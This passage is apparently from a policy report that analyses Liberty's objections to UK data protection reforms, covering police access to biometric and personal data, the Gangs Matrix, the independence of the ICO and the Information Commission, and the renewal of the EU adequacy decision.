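Liberty published a briefing on the identifier clause in March 2025. One objection in separate evidence to MPs, published by UK Parliament, was that the bill did not define the "designated persons" who would have to use the number. The evidence also listed several new flows of data that would not need parents' consent. In December 2025, the education minister Josh MacAlister replied to a related question that local data controllers would still decide the conditions for using the data (Parallel Parliament, *Children*,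 2025). Whether the identifier helps the police beyond child protection depends largely on who is designated and on what limits apply to later use.

Liberty's *Consultation Submission Making Public Services Work For You With Your Digital Identity* accepts digital ID if it is voluntary, does not link databases and is not used for policing or immigration enforcement. A number designed to link children's records could not meet the condition on linking databases, though linking records to protect a child may be easier to justify than linking them to prove an adult's identity.

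#### Passport photographs

Facial recognition has made data much easier to reuse, because a photograph taken for one purpose can identify the person in it in another setting. Liberty's *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics, Facial Recognition* (2026) opposes police searches of passport, immigration and driving licence photographs. Liberty argues that people submitted these pictures to travel or drive and never expected them to become a "digital identity parade".

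Liberty cites findings by its investigative journalism unit, Liberty Investigates, that police forces had already been making such searches of the passport database since at least 2019. The unit counted more than a thousand searches in the two years before May 2025, and 110 searches of the immigration database in 2024. The public learned of these searches mainly through journalism and freedom of information requests, though the numbers are small for national databases.

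The Home Office suggested allowing searches for serious offences, for safeguarding, or to identify people who are injured, unwell or dead. Liberty thinks this would make searches routine. If the searches go ahead, Liberty wants them limited to the most serious offences and overseen by an independent body.

Liberty's position on live facial recognition has softened. In 2021 it said that police could never use the technology lawfully in public. By 2026 it supported a general ban based on the EU's AI Act, with exceptions for the most serious crimes, imminent threats to life and searches for certain missing people. Each use would require independent authorisation. Liberty still opposes any use at protests.

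### The DUA Act's other police powers

Liberty does not appear to have published anything of its own on the DUA Act's other provisions on police data. Allied groups led the opposition to them.

The broadest change is a new legal ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which includes crime prevention and national security. A shopkeeper who relied on the ordinary "legitimate interests" ground to give the police a customer's details to help solve a theft had to weigh the customer's interests against their own. The new ground removes that requirement, though the disclosure must still be necessary.

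Big Brother Watch quoted a lawyer's warning that someone could rely on the crime provision to film their neighbours' homes. But it thought the listed uses would very likely have been lawful already, so it objected mainly to the loss of the balancing test and to ministers' power to extend the list. It does not name Liberty among the groups that supported removing clause 70, which created this ground.

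Schedule 5 of the Act relates more directly to Liberty's concern about purpose. It lists new uses, including fighting crime, that count as compatible with an organisation's original purpose for collecting the data. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* called on MPs to drop the schedule and the list of recognised legitimate interests, arguing that police access to data should not become less accountable.

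The Act also ends the requirement for police to record their justification for consulting or disclosing personal data on their systems. The government argued that an officer who had misused a database would not give an honest reason, and that systems cannot easily record a reason automatically. Big Brother Watch accepted that the requirement does not prevent all abuse, but thought it discourages casual searches. Both points are reasonable, and a false reason may also give investigators useful evidence, because they can check it against the officer's duties.

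Two further powers concern national security. According to Rights & Security International's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, "national security certificates" would let police sidestep data protection law, and "designation notices" would let them handle data under the looser rules for the intelligence services. The organisation argued in a separate briefing that neither the Conservative nor the Labour government had shown that the powers were necessary. Evidence published by UK Parliament also contains objections to the clauses.

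The same Act loosened the rules for the intelligence services. Section 80 treats one of their decisions as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Big Brother Watch pointed out that the opportunity counts even if nobody uses it. This weaker test could replace the test of meaningful human involvement for police working under a designation notice.

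### The Gangs Matrix

After the 2011 London riots, the Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix, a database of people it believed were in gangs or likely to commit violence. The reasons for including people were opaque, and the police also shared information from the database with services those people depended on. According to Liberty's 2023 submission, people listed on it risked heavier policing, eviction, exclusion from school, loss of benefits and even deportation.

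Liberty reports that the Information Commissioner found the Matrix had consistently breached data protection law since its creation, and issued an enforcement notice in 2018. Liberty also says, citing Amnesty International research, that 15% of those listed were children, some as young as 12, and 78% were Black males.

Liberty's figures on race are inconsistent. Its 2021 evidence cites Amnesty for the figure that 72% of people on the Matrix were Black, but a footnote gives 78%, from a different report and without specifying males. Both are far higher than the Black share of people responsible for serious youth violence, which the force's own figures put at 27%. The comparison is imperfect because the Matrix also covered people whom police only thought likely to commit violence, but Liberty also criticises that broad test.

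In November 2022, after a legal challenge over racial disproportionality, the force conceded that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully. It agreed to overhaul the database and remove more than a thousand names. The April 2025 letter still describes the Matrix in the present tense, as a system that "harvests" intelligence.

The signatories used the Matrix to argue against weakening the rules on solely automated decisions, but it ended on other legal grounds. The regulator relied on general data protection law, and the later challenge concerned discrimination. Public Law Project's *JCHR Evidence Data Protection Bill* (2023) instead uses the case to criticise a DPDI Bill proposal to make it easier to refuse people's requests for their own data. Someone who cannot find out that they are on a police list has little chance of challenging it. The DUA Act did not include the proposal on data requests,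 but a force that withholds the safeguards under section 50C can leave a person equally unaware of an automated decision.

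## Why did Liberty say the reforms threatened the regulator's independence?

The ICO enforces data protection law against government departments and police forces as well as companies. For example, it issued the enforcement notice over the Gangs Matrix. It also enforces freedom of information law, which lets people obtain documents that departments would rather not publish. A minister who can steer the ICO can therefore influence how it treats the rest of the government.

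In its June 2023 submission on AI, Liberty argued that the DPDI Bill would "politicise" the regulator, the ICO. It objected to proposed powers to set the ICO's priorities and approve its codes of practice. It also opposed plans to end specialist oversight of police biometrics, and complained that ICO investigations were already slow.

### A minister's list of priorities

The bill would have let the Secretary of State issue a statement of strategic priorities for data protection. The ICO would have had to take the statement into account and explain in writing how it would do so. This duty would not have applied when the ICO was dealing with a particular person, case or investigation, so a minister could not have used the statement to stop an inquiry into a department.

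The statement could still have affected which inquiries the ICO opened. If ministers had wanted departments to match their records to find benefit fraud, they could have made this kind of data sharing a priority. The ICO has limited staff, and might have moved some from auditing departments to helping them share data. It would then have opened fewer cases, even if no minister had interfered in any of them.

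When the UK government first proposed the statement in 2021, it said the power would bring the ICO into line with Ofcom, Ofwat and Ofgem, which regulate communications, water and energy. That comparison does not answer Liberty's objection, because those regulators deal mainly with companies, while the ICO also investigates the government that would have written its priorities. There is a democratic argument for the power, since a regulator has wide discretion over what to pursue and voters cannot remove it. The ICO would also still set its own operational objectives.

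### Approval of codes of practice

The ICO writes statutory codes that explain how to follow data protection law. Courts must take relevant codes into account, although breaking a code is not in itself unlawful. Under the existing procedure, the Secretary of State lays a finished code before Parliament, and either House can reject it. Under the DPDI Bill, a code would have needed the Secretary of State's approval before it went to Parliament.

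For example, the ICO might write in a code on automated decisions that an official who spends a few seconds on each computer recommendation is not meaningfully involved in the decision. If a government department relied on checks this brief, many of its decisions would be open to challenge. Under the bill, a minister in the same government could have withheld approval until the ICO changed the passage, and Parliament would not have voted on the original.

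Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, had raised this problem in the ICO's *Response to DCMS consultation "Data: a new direction"* (2021). At that time, the government wanted the power to approve complex or novel guidance as well as codes. Denham warned that this would reduce the ICO's independence and could lead to more court cases, in which it would be unclear whether the ICO or the minister should defend the guidance. She also disputed that the power would make the ICO more accountable, arguing that a minister who has approved a document is badly placed to hold the ICO responsible for the document's consequences.

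Denham supported much of the rest. She welcomed a board with a separate chair and chief executive, and new duties to consider economic growth and competition. But she wanted the chair and board, not ministers, to appoint the chief executive after consulting the Secretary of State. She also cited Convention 108+, an updated Council of Europe treaty on data protection, which requires regulators to "neither seek nor accept instructions". The power to reject a code is closer to an instruction than a list of priorities is, because the ICO would only have had to consider the priorities.

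By 2023 the government had dropped its plans to appoint the chief executive and approve ordinary guidance, but it kept the power over codes. John Edwards, who succeeded Denham in January 2022, supported the revised bill, saying it would let the ICO remain a fair and impartial regulator. His view carries weight because he would have had to work under these powers. But he could speak only for how the ICO would behave, and Liberty was worried about what ministers could do.

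### The biometrics commissioner

The Biometrics Commissioner's work includes deciding whether police may keep the DNA and fingerprints of some people they arrested but never charged. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner promotes a code of practice for cameras in public places. The Home Secretary appointed Fraser Sampson to both posts in March 2021. The government planned to simplify oversight by moving the work of both posts to the ICO. In his *DCMS Consultation* response, Sampson remarked that he already personified a "simplification".

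Sampson also objected to treating police biometrics as simply a matter of data protection. The surveillance camera code, for instance, covers technical standards and the competence of camera operators. Denham was more open to the plan. She saw overlaps with the ICO's existing work and thought a single regulator might give police more certainty, provided the government paid for it.

Liberty said the DPDI Bill would "merge" the commissioner with the ICO, and feared this would make the ICO less specialised. Liberty misdescribed the bill, which would have abolished both posts and repealed the camera code. Decisions about DNA and fingerprints would have gone to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, not to the ICO.

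Liberty's own submission includes the correction, quoting a passage from Sampson's evidence to MPs in which an expert says that "the Bill makes no provision for absorption whatsoever. It just deals with extinction". The mistake led Liberty to understate its case, because some of the commissioner's work would have ended altogether.

The government thought much of this work duplicated that of the ICO, which already regulates camera footage and biometric data that identify people. The overlap is a reasonable argument for joining up the guidance, but a less convincing one for ending work that the ICO had no duty to take on.

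### Delays and resources

Liberty said it often experienced delays in ICO investigations and that the delays were getting longer. It worried that people harmed by AI would struggle to persist with a complaint without paid staff or legal experience. The account of delays is Liberty's impression as a regular complainant, and the submission gives no number of cases or average waiting time.

Liberty's complaint was part of its wider argument about the AI white paper. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply non-binding AI principles. They accepted that some regulators might lack AI expertise, but did not promise regulators more money. Liberty also expected that bodies as different as the Food Standards Agency and the dental regulator would interpret the principles differently, which would undermine the clarity the government wanted for business.

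Open Rights Group's more recent *Reset the ICO* goes further in its criticism of the regulator. It reports that the ICO received 25,582 complaints in 2024 and took "regulatory action" in one case. These figures suggest that a complaint very rarely leads to a fine or an order, but they do not show how many complaints deserved one. In 2019/20, 46% of complaints to the ICO concerned people's requests for their own data, and the ICO can settle many such disputes by telling an organisation to reply.

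Open Rights Group also accuses the ICO of acting as a "critical friend" to government, and more than 70 organisations and experts have called for an inquiry. If the accusation is fair, the ICO was deferring to departments before ministers gained any new power over it. In that case, defeating the proposals Liberty opposed would preserve the ICO's legal independence but would not make it more willing to act independently.

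The DUA Act may shorten the queue by requiring organisations to have their own complaints procedure. The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) gives 19 June 2026 as the start date for this duty. Denham supported the idea in 2021 because it would let the ICO concentrate on the cases that most needed it. But someone in dispute with a police force may have to complain to the force again before the regulator gets involved.

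### What survived in the DUA Act

Labour's bill left out all three of the changes to oversight that Liberty had criticised.

| Proposal | Outcome in the DUA Act |
|---|---|
| Statement of strategic priorities | Dropped |
| Ministerial approval of codes | Dropped, though ministers can make regulations requiring the ICO to write a code on a particular subject |
| Abolition of the biometrics and camera posts | Dropped |
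| Board in place of a single Commissioner | Kept |
| Duties to consider innovation and competition | Kept, with an added duty concerning children |

The power to require a code lets a minister choose its topic but not veto its contents. Parliament still sees the regulator's version before approving a new code.

The future of the biometrics posts is less settled. In December 2025 the Home Office reopened the question of oversight when it began consulting on a new legal framework for police biometrics (*Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, 2025). In its response to the Home Office consultation (2026), the ICO supported responsible police use of facial recognition and welcomed clearer rules, but said data protection law "must remain central". Keeping it central would preserve a large role for the ICO whatever happens to the biometrics commissioner.

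### The Information Commission

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which is responsible for the Information Commission within government, announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the Commission had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026. The Commission's members share responsibility for decisions that the law previously assigned to one person, while the regulator's powers remain the same.

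The King appoints the chair on the Secretary of State's recommendation, and the Secretary of State appoints the other non-executive members. The non-executive members choose the chief executive after consulting the Secretary of State, which is close to what Denham asked for. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026) records that a minister told the Lords in March 2026 that such arrangements were "commonplace for UK regulators".

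Ministers already chose the single Commissioner under the old system, so their influence over appointments is not new. A board also makes the regulator less dependent on one person's resolve. But if a government filled most of the seats with people sympathetic to it, making decisions collectively would offer little protection.

The ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026) announced the first appointments on 15 July. One of the seven, Scott McPherson, had been a director general at four government departments, according to Markson's *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (2026). That experience could help the Commission understand the departments it regulates, and it does not show that he would favour them.

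The Commission began work without a permanent chair. Edwards had become its first chair in August 2025, while still running the ICO, but resigned in June 2026 after admitting to "inappropriate" humour (Stan, 2026, *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*). Recruitment was still under way at the end of September, and the chief executive, Paul Arnold, holds the post on an interim basis.

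On 26 November the government launched a review of the Information Commission's culture, accountability and governance. DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) says that the barrister Karon Monaghan will also examine the Commission's relationship with the department. A department could use such a review to put pressure on its regulator, but an independent lawyer is leading this one, the department consulted the Commission's board on the terms of reference, and the findings are to be published in early 2027.

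The Act also sets the regulator's principal objective, which is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use it. The regulator must also consider, where it thinks them relevant, the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, the prevention of crime, public and national security, and the protection of children.

Parliament set these duties, so a minister cannot rewrite them to suit a new policy, as one could with a statement of priorities. The duties also leave the regulator to judge what is relevant. But a company or department that wants lighter treatment can now argue that the regulator must consider innovation. Liberty had objected to the same emphasis on innovation in the AI white paper.

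### The EU adequacy decision

An EU adequacy decision lets organisations send personal data from the EU to another country without extra safeguards, because the European Commission considers that country's protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. If the UK lost its decision, a British company receiving customer data from France would usually need special contract terms and a risk assessment.

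Liberty's paragraphs on the ICO do not mention adequacy. Its warning elsewhere in the submission of a "collision course with the EU" concerned the UK's refusal to ban certain kinds of AI. *DCMS Data Reform Consultation* (2021), by the international digital rights group Access Now, called the ICO's independence "of paramount importance" to keeping the adequacy decision, and warned of billions in losses without it. Denham was more cautious, describing independence as an important element in securing future adequacy agreements.

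The UK has kept its adequacy status. The European Commission extended its original 2021 decisions, which were due to expire in June 2025, by six months to assess the DUA Act. In December 2025 it renewed them until December 2031. EU law requires the Commission to consider whether a country has an effective, independent regulator, so the renewal means it accepted the planned board. It also means the Commission did not think the end of the old Article 22 made UK protection inadequate.

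In non-binding opinions in October 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, welcomed the continuing similarity between UK and EU law. But it asked the Commission to look more closely at ministers' powers to change the UK rules by regulations, including the rules on automated decisions and the governance of the regulator.

The European Commission's renewal of its adequacy decision counts against any claim that the reforms as enacted would end the UK's adequacy status. The renewal is weaker evidence about the DPDI Bill, because the Commission never had to decide whether a regulator whose codes needed a minister's approval was independent enough. The Commission can also suspend or repeal the decision before 2031, and it would have a reason to review the decision if ministers used Article 22D to treat a token human check as meaningful.
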